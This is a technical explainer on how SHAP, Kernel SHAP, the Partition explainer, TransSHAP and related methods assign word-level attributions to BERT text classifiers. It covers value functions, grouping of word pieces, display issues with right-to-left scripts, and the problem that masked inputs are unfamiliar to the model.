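The way words are removed from a text can greatly change the outputs that SHAP divides among them. *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, an example in the SHAP library's documentation, applies DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to the text "I like this movie." The log odds of "positive" are 5.16. Replacing "like this" with two [MASK] tokens lowers them to 0.60, a probability of 65%. Replacing the same words with a single "..." lowers them only to 4.22, a probability of 99%. Removing "like this" therefore lowers the log odds by 4.56 under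 the first rule and 0.94 under the second. The Shapley formula can be applied to either set of outputs.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three standard choices of v and call the choice often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution:

- The conditional value averages the output over inputs that share the words in S. For "not ___ film", it would fill the gap with words that are likely in that context.
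- The marginal value fills the gap with replacements drawn without regard to the remaining words.
- The single-reference value uses one fixed stand-in, such as [MASK].

Conditional and marginal values agree only if the inputs are statistically independent, which the words of a sentence are not. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value but approximated it by assuming independence, because the conditional averages are hard to compute. SHAP values for BERT usually depart from the original definition in a second way, by using a single reference instead of an average.

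### Kernel SHAP: Shapley values from a regression

The Shapley formula looks nothing like LIME's regression, but Lundberg and Lee showed that the regression produces Shapley values if one changes its settings. It has to drop the penalty on large scores and reproduce the classifier's output exactly for both the empty and the full text. Every other set S gets the weight

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

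where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. This is the Shapley kernel, and the method is Kernel SHAP. For the empty and the full text the formula divides by zero, so their weight is infinite. In practice, software enforces the exact match through two constraints, φ_0 = v(∅) and φ_1 + … + φ_M = v(N) − v(∅).

One can derive the kernel by solving the regression with unknown weights. Measure all outputs relative to the empty text, so that v(∅) = 0, and let the weight π_s depend only on the number of words *s* in the set. The scores that minimise the weighted squared error under the constraint are

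φ_i = K + (1/A) · Σ_(S containing i) π_s · v(S), where A = Σ_s π_s · C(M − 2, s − 1)

Both sums leave out the full text. K is the same for every word and makes the scores add up to v(N).

The Shapley formula can be rearranged into the same shape. In it, v(S) counts positively for the words in S and negatively for the others. Adding the same amount to all words' scores removes the negative terms, and v(S) is then multiplied by

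(s − 1)! · (M − s − 1)! / (M − 1)! = M / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

The regression gives Shapley values if π_s/A equals this multiplier, so π_s must be proportional to it. The Shapley kernel meets this condition, and its scaling makes A equal to (M − 1)/M.

For three words, all six sets of one or two words get the same weight, 1/3, and A is 2/3. Each score is then K plus half the sum of the outputs for the sets that contain the word. These sums are −4 for "not", +2 for "good" and +1 for "film", so the halves are −2, +1 and +0.5. LIME approaches these same scores with equal weights. They add up to −0.5, but the final scores must add up to the full text's output, −2. K is added to all three scores, so it must be −0.5, and the final scores are −2.5, +0.5 and 0. The false score for "film" disappears because the fit now has to match the output for the full text, which is almost absent from LIME's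 sample.

The Shapley kernel also treats distance differently from LIME's. LIME's weight falls as words are removed, so in a text of twenty distinct words, a copy that lacks one word has a weight of 0.99 and a copy with only one word left has a weight of 0.008. The Shapley kernel gives both copies a weight of 0.05, and its weight is lowest for sets of ten words, at about one millionth each. Of the more than one million sets, the 40 that contain or lack just one word have 30% of the total weight. Kernel SHAP's scores therefore depend as much on nearly empty copies of the text as on nearly complete ones, though they are "local" in the sense that they concern the words of one text.

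### The cost of an exact answer

The exact Shapley formula uses all 2^M subsets of the M words, which takes 1,048,576 model calls for a text of twenty words. The regression form needs just as many calls if it includes every subset. Lundberg and Lee give its computational complexity as on the order of 2^M + M³, where M³ is for solving the regression.

To avoid running the model on every subset of words, one can add the words one at a time in random orders and average each word's effect. Kernel SHAP instead samples subsets and fits all the scores together, so each model call contributes to every word's score. Lundberg and Lee compared the two methods on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its inputs and one that used only three of a hundred. Kernel SHAP needed fewer calls to reach accurate values, particularly with a lasso step that dropped inputs with little effect. In the same experiment,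 LIME's scores sometimes settled on clearly different values, however many calls it made.

According to the SHAP documentation, Kernel SHAP by default evaluates the model 2M + 2,048 times for a text of M words, or 2,088 times for twenty words. This is enough to include every subset of the words in texts of up to eleven words. For twenty words it covers about 0.2% of the subsets, so the scores are estimates and vary between runs.

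### What the SHAP library does with text

Most people who apply SHAP to BERT use the Python library of the same name, whose current documentation describes several algorithms. The main interface, *Explainer*, chooses one based on the model and the masker, the component that hides parts of the input (SHAP). For text, it uses the Partition explainer by default, not Kernel SHAP. The DistilBERT example prints the Partition explainer's name when it runs, and the selection rule is in *_explainer.py*, the interface's source file.

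#### The text masker

The text masker splits the text with the model's own tokenizer, so each word piece is a separate player. It replaces hidden tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, which is [MASK] for BERT, or with "..." if the tokenizer has none. It can also be set to use a single replacement for a run of hidden tokens. According to the SHAP documentation, the masker returns only one altered text for each subset, so SHAP does not average over possible replacements. In the terms above, v is a single-reference value.

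The constant φ_0, called the base value in the library, is the output for the same text with its words masked. It differs slightly between reviews. In the DistilBERT example, it is −0.25 in log odds for one film review and −0.16 for another. A word's score is its share of the change in output between the masked review and the full one.

The library explains whatever numbers the classifier returns, which for a standard classification pipeline are probabilities. A good reason to convert them to log odds is that probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1, which affects SHAP in the same way as LIME. SHAP's example recommends the conversion for a different reason, saying that the scores then add up correctly to the output, but they add up on either scale because local accuracy holds for any v.

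#### Splitting the text into groups

The masker also arranges the tokens in a binary tree. The whole text is at the top and splits into two groups, and each group splits again until only single tokens remain. The groups are stretches of neighbouring tokens and roughly follow the structure of the text.

The Partition explainer works down this tree. Call the two groups at the top L and R. After computing the outputs for the empty and the full text, it runs the classifier with only L visible and with only R visible. The score of L as a whole is the average of its effect when R is hidden and its effect when R is visible:

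φ_L = ½ · [ v(L) − v(∅) ] + ½ · [ v(N) − v(R) ]

The explainer calculates R's score in the same way. It then splits L into two smaller groups and repeats the calculation, once with R hidden and once with R visible, and averages the results. This amounts to a Shapley value that uses only the orders in which the tokens of each group enter consecutively.

The SHAP documentation calls the Partition explainer's scores Owen values, after a 1977 extension of the Shapley value to players who belong to groups. Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a master's thesis on the explainer, points out that Owen's definition has only one level of groups. Scores for groups within groups are Winter values, from a 1989 paper. Fulop's code entered the library in version 0.48.0 in June 2025. A newer example in the documentation uses the term "binary winter values", but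 the explainer's page still uses "Owen values".

#### How grouping changes the scores

Every possible grouping of the words in "not good film" gives the ordinary Shapley values, because "good" enters before "not" in half of the orders that any tree permits. The two words therefore share their interaction equally. This holds for any classifier whose words interact only in pairs. When three or more words interact, the grouping can change the values.

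Suppose the log odds of a complaint are 6 if the text contains "scrolling" together with "slow" or "laggy" or both, and 0 otherwise. For the text "slow laggy scrolling", the scores are as follows:

| Permitted orders | slow | laggy | scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six (Shapley values) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "slow laggy" stay together | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| "laggy scrolling" stay together | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

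All three rows add up to 6. In the second, a group gets the credit it would have had as a single player, an advantage that the documentation emphasises. "Slow laggy" gets 3, half the total, whereas the ordinary Shapley values give the two adjectives only 2 in total because they duplicate each other. The third row is harder to defend, because "slow" and "laggy" are interchangeable in this classifier, yet one gets nothing and the other 1.5, purely because of where the tree splits the text. Winter values satisfy symmetry only between members of the same group. They have the other three properties, which is another reason that Lundberg and Lee's theorem needs symmetry.

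The difference between the scores and Shapley values on real BERT classifiers depends on how strongly groups of three or more words interact. Fulop found the scores close to the exact Shapley values for a model that predicts house prices from eight inputs, but this is weak evidence for BERT, where every token's vector can depend on every other token.

#### Counting the model calls

For a sentence of 20 tokens, including [CLS] and the separator, a balanced tree has groups of 20, 10 and 5 tokens, then of 3 and 2. The explainer makes two calls each time it splits a group, and the number of contexts in which it has to split a group doubles with each level. In all, this comes to

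2 + 2 + 8 + 32 + 128 + 128 = 300 calls

The first 2 are for the empty text and the full text, and the others are for the five levels of splits. According to the documentation, the number of calls on a balanced tree grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens, so twice as many tokens need about four times as many calls. An uneven tree needs more calls.

| Method, for 20 tokens | Model calls |
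|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 |
| LIME, default | 5,000 |
| Kernel SHAP, default | 2,088 |
| Partition explainer, balanced tree | 300 |
| Partition explainer, one context per group | 40 |

The last row refers to the *fixed_context* option. When it is set to 1, the explainer splits each group only once, with all the text outside the group visible. Separating 20 tokens takes 19 splits. Each split takes two calls, so with the first two calls the total is 40. The library's tutorial on plotting text explanations uses this setting.

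The Partition explainer's 300 calls and Kernel SHAP's 2,088 produce different kinds of scores. If the Partition explainer completes the tree, its scores are exact for the permitted orders. Kernel SHAP estimates the ordinary Shapley values, which average over all orders, and its estimates contain sampling error unless it covers every subset.

#### When a word score is a phrase score

The Partition explainer often stops before it reaches single tokens. The default limit in SHAP's *_partition.py* is 500 calls to the model, and even a balanced tree exceeds this at 27 tokens. The explainer therefore splits the groups with the largest effect on the output first. When it reaches the limit, it leaves the remaining groups whole and divides each group's score equally among its tokens.

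In texts longer than a sentence, many of the "word scores" are thus equal shares of a phrase's score. In one of the DistilBERT explanations, the words "it is to good" have a joint score of 1.45 in log odds. Each token gets a quarter of it, about 0.36, even though "good" probably accounts for most of the effect. The next two groups in that review, "TV sci" and "-fi", split the word "sci-fi". SHAP's *text plot* includes a review in which a passage of 82 tokens has a single score of 1.31, or 0.016 per token. The plot displays such a passage as one unit, and also merges small groups whose tokens interact strongly. A program that reads the list of token scores gets 82 small, equal numbers and could easily treat all of these words as unimportant.

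Raising the limit lets the explainer split more groups but requires more calls. Readers of a published explanation should find out which algorithm produced it. ferret, an explanation library that also wraps LIME, labels its version "Partition SHAP". Other accounts are less explicit. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) gives the Shapley formula over all subsets but uses the SHAP library's text masker, which defaults to the Partition explainer. Ghosh then adds the word-piece scores to get one score per word.

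A user can still apply Kernel SHAP to text, but can't pass it a sentence directly. The library's version expects a numerical table of inputs and a second table of background data, which it uses to fill in missing values (SHAP). The user therefore needs code that turns rows of numbers back into texts that BERT can read, a problem TransSHAP's developers took on.

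## How did TransSHAP adapt SHAP to BERT's word pieces?

TransSHAP gives Kernel SHAP whole words, coded as numbers, and splits them into word pieces only when the text goes to BERT. Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues released it as a Python library in *BERT meets Shapley* (2021), when SHAP did not support models like BERT.

Kernel SHAP expects a table of numbers in which each column always holds the same kind of information, such as a customer's age, so values from the background data can fill any gap. A sentence has no fixed columns, and swapping individual word pieces would break words apart. Replacing "scroll" with "menu", for instance, would turn "scrolling" into "menu" followed by "##ing".

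### From words to numbers and back

With invented numbers, the steps for "The scrolling is slow!" are as follows:

1. TransSHAP splits the text into words, emojis and selected punctuation marks.
2. It gives each distinct word or mark a number, so the review becomes the row 12, 845, 7, 310, 3.
3. Kernel SHAP chooses which columns to keep and fills the rest from a background text. Suppose it keeps "scrolling" and "slow", and the background text is "we love this new song", or 44, 91, 19, 260, 702. The result is 44, 845, 19, 310, 702.
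4. TransSHAP looks the numbers up and gets "we scrolling this slow song".
5. BERT's tokenizer splits this into "we", "scroll", "##ing", "this", "slow" and "song".
6. BERT returns a probability for each class, and Kernel SHAP uses these probabilities to fit the scores.

"Scrolling" is added to or removed from the text as a whole word, so it gets one score. The numbers that represent words are arbitrary labels, so they can safely be copied from row to row, but arithmetic on them, such as averaging several background texts into one, would produce arbitrary words.

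With background texts, the scores divide up the difference between the prediction for this review and the average prediction for those texts. The score for "slow" is therefore relative to the words that other texts have in its place, whereas with the SHAP library's text masker it is relative to [MASK].

As step 4 shows, and as Kokalj and colleagues acknowledge, sampling words at random can produce "unintelligible and grammatically wrong sentences". BERT's output on such sentences may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. The researchers planned to have a language model pick replacements that suit the context, and expected this to make the scores faster to compute and less variable.

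Kokalj and colleagues demonstrated TransSHAP on a classifier that sorts tweets into positive, negative and neutral. They fine-tuned CroSloEngual BERT, a model for Croatian, Slovenian and English, on 87,428 English tweets that people had labelled. The classifier's accuracy was 66.6%, but word scores can still explain its wrong predictions, since they describe what the classifier did. They removed most punctuation but kept exclamation and question marks, which get their own scores in TransSHAP but not in LIME's default settings.

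### Showing the scores in sentence order

LIME's usual chart sorts words by the size of their scores, and the SHAP display in Kokalj and colleagues' comparison uses longer arrows for stronger effects. Both make it hard to see which words were next to each other. TransSHAP draws a vertical bar for each word, in sentence order. Below the chart, it prints the text with words that clearly supported the prediction in green and those that clearly opposed it in red. In one tweet that the classifier labelled negative, "hate" has a large supporting score and "lol" a small opposing one.

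Kokalj and colleagues showed the three displays to researchers and PhD students, most of whom had some experience with classifiers or explanation methods. They received 38 completed surveys:

| Display | Mean score for layout (1 to 5) | Would use it | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransSHAP | 3.66 | 42.1% | 40.0% |
| LIME | 3.13 | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 2.42 | 34.2% | 5.7% |

TransSHAP had the best layout score, but more people chose LIME as their favourite. Only a few respondents separated the two. Seventeen would use LIME and sixteen would use TransSHAP. The first-choice percentages are consistent with 35 votes rather than 38, with 19 for LIME, 14 for TransSHAP and two for SHAP. If two displays were equally popular, chance alone would produce a gap of five or more votes about half the time.

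Every respondent judged the displays on the same example. The survey did not test whether the scores were faithful to the classifier. The LIME display showed LIME's own scores, so respondents may have been reacting to the scores as well as the layout.

Separate bars keep a word's length from distorting how people judge its score, an advantage that such a survey can't reveal. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short reviews, with each word coloured by a random score. The workers rated how important a word was to the model. At the same colour, longer words got higher ratings, up to a length of about eight letters, and so did words with strong sentiment. In a follow-up with 60 people, showing the scores as bars removed the effect of word length, probably because long words no longer had a larger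 coloured area. Most of the other distortions remained. TransSHAP's bar chart probably shares this advantage, but its coloured text doesn't.

### Scoring words or adding up word pieces

The SHAP library can now explain BERT without TransSHAP's conversion into numbers. It accepts any function that takes a list of texts and returns scores for the classes, and it displays the word scores in sentence order. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* applies the library to a BERT classifier for six emotions, with a simple tokenizer that keeps words whole. For "i didnt feel humiliated", the log odds of sadness are 5.63. "Humiliated" contributes 6.54, "feel" 1.22 and "didnt" only −0.09, which suggests that the classifier largely ignores the negation.

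Switching to whole words this way can also change how SHAP removes words. The simple tokenizer in the example has no mask token, so SHAP's text masker replaces words with "..." instead of [MASK]. To change only the unit, a user has to set the mask token to [MASK].

Ghosh instead adds up the scores of a word's pieces, on the grounds that this preserves the additive property of Shapley values. But scores computed for whole words also add up to the model's output, so this property doesn't show which method is better.

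The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a text consists of the pieces "scroll", "##ing" and "slow", and a classifier's log odds of a complaint are 6 under one of the conditions below and 0 otherwise.

| When the log odds are 6 | scroll | ##ing | slow | "scrolling", summed | "scrolling", scored as a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pieces are present | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| "slow" and at least one other piece are present | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
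| "scroll" and "slow" are present | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With whole words as the units, the classifier needs both "scrolling" and "slow" in all three cases, so each gets 3 of the 6 points. With word pieces, the scores depend on how the pieces combine. If the classifier needs every piece, a word gets more credit when the tokenizer splits it into more pieces. A drug name in five pieces would get 5 points and "slow" only 1. If any one piece is enough, as in the second row, the split word gets too little credit.

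*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) explains where such differences come from. Its measures concern a model's accuracy over a dataset, but the same algebra applies to a single prediction. The inputs in an interaction share its effect equally, so both methods give the same total for interactions inside a word, or between one piece of it and one piece of another word. The totals can differ only when at least three pieces interact and they span more than one word. BERT can easily produce such interactions, since it may need all the pieces to recognise a word and the neighbouring words to interpret it.

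Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proved in *groupShapley* that the two methods agree if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one per group of inputs, and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters when the value function replaces removed inputs based on the ones that remain. If it always replaces them with [MASK], only interactions between groups can make the methods disagree. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing, which takes longer and doesn't generally give proper Shapley values for the groups.

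Grouping 20 word pieces into 15 words cuts the number of subsets by a factor of 32. *The Query Channel* (2026) makes the related argument that, with a fixed number of model calls, splitting text more finely may make faithful scores harder to recover because there are more combinations to explore.

If the tree in SHAP's Partition explainer joins the pieces of each word before anything else, the pieces' scores add up to the score the word would get as a single unit in that tree.

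Some researchers take the largest score among a word's pieces instead of the sum. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses this rule to compare the scores from attribution methods for BERT with the words that people had marked as important. With this rule, a word doesn't score higher just because it has many pieces, but the word scores no longer add up to the output. If a word's two pieces score 1.5 and −1.0, the maximum is 1.5 and the sum is 0.5, so two studies could report different word scores from the same SHAP run.

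### Phrases as units

People often read words as parts of phrases, which affects how they interpret word scores. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues had 100 people rate the importance of words in coloured Wikipedia sentences. Some saw random scores and others saw SHAP values. In both groups, the score of a neighbouring word affected the rating. If two words formed a phrase, such as "New York", a high score for one could make the other seem more important. Unrelated neighbours tended to have the opposite effect, at least with the random scores. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should present scores word by word.

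In the earlier example, "not good film", SHAP gives "not" −2.5 and "good" +0.5. Treating "not good" as one unit gives −2, which is easier to read and equals the effect of removing the phrase. But a single score can't show which word in the phrase mattered.

#### GrammarSHAP

*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) uses a parser to divide each sentence into nested grammatical phrases. A modified Kernel SHAP then hides or shows each phrase as a whole, and repeats this at several levels, from single words to full sentences.

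Their first version filled gaps with background text, as TransSHAP does. It was slow because the classifier had to process each combination with many background texts, and it highlighted only phrases that agreed with the overall prediction. It also gave BERT's separator token a high score, since background texts could insert separators in the middle of a sentence. Replacing the background text with [MASK] solved the separator problem and made the explainer 60 times faster.

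Mosca and colleagues tested GrammarSHAP on DistilBERT classifiers for film reviews and compared it with the Partition explainer and with ordinary Kernel SHAP scores summed over the same phrases. On a laptop, an explanation took about three minutes with GrammarSHAP, two seconds with the Partition explainer and an hour with the summed scores. In the examples they show, only GrammarSHAP picked out both positive and negative passages in fine detail. But GrammarSHAP differs from ordinary Kernel SHAP in its grouping and its removal rule, so the comparison can't show which difference helped. They judged the explanations by eye and name the lack of quantitative tests as a limitation.

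#### C-SHAP

C-SHAP uses a list of fixed expressions instead of a parser. Menzio, Fersini and Paris (2025), in *C-SHAP*, took 492 terms from a financial glossary and made the explainer hide or show all the words of a term together. They applied it to FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, which classified the sentiment of Federal Reserve minutes and speeches. One sentence, which FinBERT rated positive, mentions "widening interest rate differentials":

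| | widening | interest | rate | differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | +0.052 | +0.024 | −0.006 | +0.067 |
| C-SHAP | +0.076 | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.018 |

Ordinary SHAP gives "interest" and "rate" scores with opposite signs, which Menzio and colleagues call counterintuitive. C-SHAP gives them equal scores. Both words have small scores under both methods, compared with 0.20 for "strength" elsewhere in the sentence. The score for "differentials", which isn't part of the term "interest rate", changes the most.

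Three financial experts compared the methods on 75 sentences containing "interest rate" or "interest rates". The explanations were equivalent in 16 cases. In the other 59, a majority preferred C-SHAP in 54 and SHAP in five. This is evidence of plausibility, but the comparison favoured C-SHAP because the experts had to check whether the two words' scores had the same direction and size, which C-SHAP is built to ensure. Menzio and colleagues also say C-SHAP is more closely associated with the model's behaviour, but they don't report a test such as deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring the change in FinBERT's output.

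The baseline may also have been partly at fault. Menzio and colleagues call it Kernel SHAP, but it gives "between" and the following "the" exactly the same score, and "United" and "States" also have identical scores. This suggests that they used the Partition explainer and that it stopped before reaching single words. The odd split between "interest" and "rate" might then partly reflect where the explainer's tree divided the sentence.

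### Displays for right-to-left languages

Showing words in sentence order works only if the software draws the words correctly. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik examined SHAP and LIME charts for Arabic, Persian, Urdu and Hebrew, which are written from right to left. The scores were valid, but the charts showed the letters in the wrong order. In the three languages that use Arabic script, the charts also showed letters separately that should be joined. Matplotlib, the plotting library that draws the labels for both methods, caused these errors.

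To measure the damage, Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as chart labels and had text-recognition software read them back. The table gives the share of characters that differed from the original. SHAP-RTL is their replacement for the label-drawing step. The last row shows roughly how well the software can do on correctly drawn text.

| | Arabic | Persian | Hebrew | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
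| Standard labels, Matplotlib 3.10.8 | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.842 | 0.979 |
| Common workaround, Matplotlib 3.10.8 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.131 | 0.998 |
| Standard labels, Matplotlib 3.11.0 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.147 | 0.344 |
| Common workaround, Matplotlib 3.11.0 | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.838 | 0.981 |
| SHAP-RTL, both versions | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.136 | 0.361 |
| Reference for the recognition software | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.236 | 0.374 |

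The common workaround reorders and joins the letters before plotting. It failed for Urdu because it relies on special characters that the Urdu font lacks. Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, corrected most of the standard labels but reversed the text that the workaround had already reordered. Updating Matplotlib can therefore make readable charts unreadable without any error message.

SHAP-RTL corrects how letters are ordered and joined and chooses a suitable font for each language, but its charts still run from left to right. A chart like TransSHAP's would also need to place its bars from right to left. Zia and Malik measured whether software could read the labels, but they have not yet tested the charts with native speakers.

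They used classifiers based on word counts, whose inputs are whole words and word pairs. With BERT, they would have to choose the unit again. A fragment of a word in Arabic script has no valid form on its own, so software has to combine the word pieces into words before it can draw readable labels.

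## Does removing words give BERT text it cannot judge?

LIME and SHAP calculate their scores from BERT's outputs on texts with words removed, such as "The scrolling is!", which hardly anyone would write. BERT returns a probability for such a text, just as it does for a normal review. But that probability may partly reflect the broken sentence, and this effect then becomes part of the missing word's score.

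Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." A sentiment classifier rated it positive with a probability of 0.979. They replaced the comma before "great" with BERT's padding token, which normally fills the unused space after a short text, and the probability fell to 0.890. This drop gives the comma a score of about 1.75 in log odds. Replacing the comma with the word "a" lowered the probability only to 0.977, which would make the score about 0.09. Most of the comma's apparent importance therefore came from the padding token.

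Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that the score is correct for any single trained model, since the replacement is the only change to the input and so must have caused the drop. They object that the output on the altered text can depend largely on BERT's random starting weights and training settings. This would happen, for example, if BERT were fine-tuned on a dictionary that labels single words as positive or negative, because replacing the only word with [MASK] leaves an input that never occurs in the training data.

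Suppose two such classifiers, trained from different random starts, both give "good" log odds of 3.0. The first gives [MASK] alone log odds of 0.5, and the second gives it −1.0. The score for "good" is 2.5 in the first and 4.0 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. Hase and colleagues argue that people expect a score to reflect what a model learned from its data, but that these scores partly reflect chance.

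### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how an intervention on the input changes the output, and validity means that the model's training covered such interventions.

The dictionary classifier meets the first condition, because replacing "good" with [MASK] lowers the log odds by exactly the word's score. It fails the second, because its training texts never included [MASK]. LIME's false score for "film" in "not good film" fails the agreement condition. Training the classifier on texts with gaps would not correct this score, because the error comes from LIME, not the classifier.

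Madsen, Ismail and colleagues conclude that SHAP and similar methods violate validity on ordinary models. They work at Guide Labs, whose own language model learns from masked text, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but for a normally fine-tuned BERT it follows from the definition of validity. It doesn't show that any particular score is wrong, because that depends on how BERT behaves on the altered texts, and this behavior differs between removal rules.

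### What each removal rule asks of BERT

| Removal rule | Input without "slow" | What is unusual for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The scrolling is! | Broken grammar, and later words move forward |
| [MASK] | The scrolling is [MASK]! | A token from pre-training that fine-tuning did not use |
| Unknown-word token | The scrolling is [UNK]! | A token for text outside the vocabulary |
| Attention masking | The scrolling is! | A position that no token can attend to |
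| Sampled word | The scrolling is smooth! | Nothing, but the text has a new meaning |

Researchers disagree most about [MASK]. Kim and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they thought it would obviously cause the problem, since the classifier never sees it in training. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a [MASK] token to hide words from large generative models and describes the result as free of such artefacts. Both views are partly right for BERT. Its pre-training did include [MASK], but according to *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023), models of this kind usually see only 12% or 15% of tokens masked and may forget the token's role during fine-tuning. LIME hides about half the words on average and sometimes all of them. In pre-training, [MASK] also marked a word to be guessed,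 whereas LIME and SHAP use it to mark a word as absent.

Hase and colleagues compared five removal rules on BERT and RoBERTa, a later encoder with nearly the same design. They fine-tuned ten copies of each model on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and ten on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. The two best rules were [MASK] and attention masking. For BERT, the better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 points on SNLI and 2.4 on SST-2. Replacing a token's vector with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than [MASK] on SST-2. Replacing tokens with sampled words and averaging the outputs was often more than ten points worse than the best rule.

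Hase and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input. This works well for comparing [MASK] with deletion, because both remove the same information, but less well for sampled words. If "smooth" replaces "slow", a good classifier should change its answer, which would count as an error in the experiment. The results therefore support [MASK] or attention masking over deletion, but they don't show that sampled words are less familiar to BERT.

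### Missing information or damage?

Removing one word usually has little effect on accuracy. In *Double Trouble* (2021), Pham, Bui and colleagues deleted one token from each text and found that a BERT classifier's accuracy on film-review sentences fell by 3.5 points, from 87.8%. It fell by 16.4 points on LIME's altered copies, which lack many words. On SNLI, the losses were 4.9 and 25.7 points. The objection that BERT cannot judge altered text therefore matters more for LIME and SHAP than for methods that remove one word at a time. But these losses don't measure the problem directly, because a text that lacks half its words also contains less evidence.

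A fully masked text gives a clearer test. Only its length is left, so a classifier can usually do no better than choosing the most common class every time. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar found that normally fine-tuned RoBERTa models did worse than this. Missing information can't explain the result, because a model that had learned to handle fully masked text would at least match the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. SHAP's base value is the output for such a text, so the problem can affect all its word scores.

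Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call a systematic shift of this kind missingness bias. They measure how far the mix of predicted classes on altered inputs, p′, departs from the mix on complete inputs, p:

bias = Σ_c p′_c · ln(p′_c / p_c)

If a classifier labels half of all complete reviews as complaints but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37. If the percentage stays the same, the bias is 0. But some shifts are reasonable. For example, a spam filter should find less spam once the suspicious words are removed.

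Suppose such a bias makes every [MASK] raise the log odds of complaint by 0.3, whichever word it replaces. Keeping a word means one fewer mask, so every word's LIME and SHAP scores fall by 0.3. In "The scrolling is slow!", the score for "slow" falls from 2.6 to 2.3 and that for "the" from 0 to −0.3. The ranking is unchanged, but a neutral word now seems to count against a complaint. If the bias is larger when the verb is masked than when "the" is masked, the ranking can change too.

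Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the model's outputs without retraining it. They fit a linear function of the logits, which takes six numbers for two classes, so that the corrected prediction on an altered input matches the original prediction on the complete one. They recommend fitting separate corrections for different shares of missing words. This matters for BERT because a single correction may do little. If the two logits are always equal and opposite, it multiplies the log odds by one constant and adds another, so LIME's word scores all change by the same factor and keep their relative sizes. They showed better LIME and SHAP explanations on brain scans, but their language experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a decoder, on medical questions, so the benefit for BERT is still untested.

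### Filling the gaps with plausible words

Kim and colleagues avoid broken text by having BERT's original language model suggest words for the gap. They run the classifier with each suggestion and average the outputs, weighting each by the probability that the language model gives the word:

P(class | text without word i) = Σ_w P(w | rest of the text) · P(class | text with w in place of word i)

The word's score is the original log odds minus the log odds of this average. Sarpong and Commey's conditional value uses the same idea. Trying every word in the vocabulary would be slow, so Kim and colleagues use only suggestions with a probability above 0.00001.

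In their tests on SST-2, this method gave words that people had labelled neutral an average score of 0.053, against 0.175 when the padding token replaced them. It also did best in a test that replaced the highest-scoring words and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. That test used BERT's suggestions as replacements, just as the method itself does. Pham and colleagues therefore ran it both ways on SST-2. The numbers below are the areas under the confidence curve, where lower is better:

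| How the test removes words | Scores from BERT's suggestions | Scores from plain deletion |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's suggestions | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |

Each method wins the test that uses its own removal rule, so neither result can decide between them.

Pham and colleagues also found that predictable words get scores near zero. In "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979. Suppose the classifier's probability of "positive" is 0.95 with "stepping" and 0.05 with any other word. The average weighted by BERT's probabilities is 0.979 × 0.95 + 0.021 × 0.05 ≈ 0.93, so the word's score is only about 0.3 in log odds. Comparing the text with a version that has a different word there would give 5.9. Even when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer, the scores for such words stayed near zero.

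They call this a flaw, but whether it is one depends on what the score is for. "Stepping" adds almost no information to a sentence that already contains "stone", so a score near zero is a reasonable measure of what the word adds but a poor measure of whether the classifier uses it.

#### BERT-written replacements in LIME

Filling gaps with natural words did not make LIME's word scores match people's choices better in a test by Pham and colleagues, although LIME removes many words at once and so should benefit more from such replacements. They made 1,000 altered copies of each text, filled every gap with BERT's most likely word, and compared the resulting scores with the words that people had marked in the film reviews behind SST-2. The F1 score, which combines the share of highlighted words that were right with the share of right words that were highlighted, was 0.557, against 0.568 for plain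 LIME. Training BERT further on film reviews before it filled the gaps did not help.

The replacements did slightly better in another test. Pham and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of words and trained new classifiers on what was left. In every case, accuracy fell slightly more when LIME had used BERT's replacements to score the words, which suggests that they helped it find more of the words useful for the task. But the new classifiers may rely on different words from the classifier that LIME was explaining.

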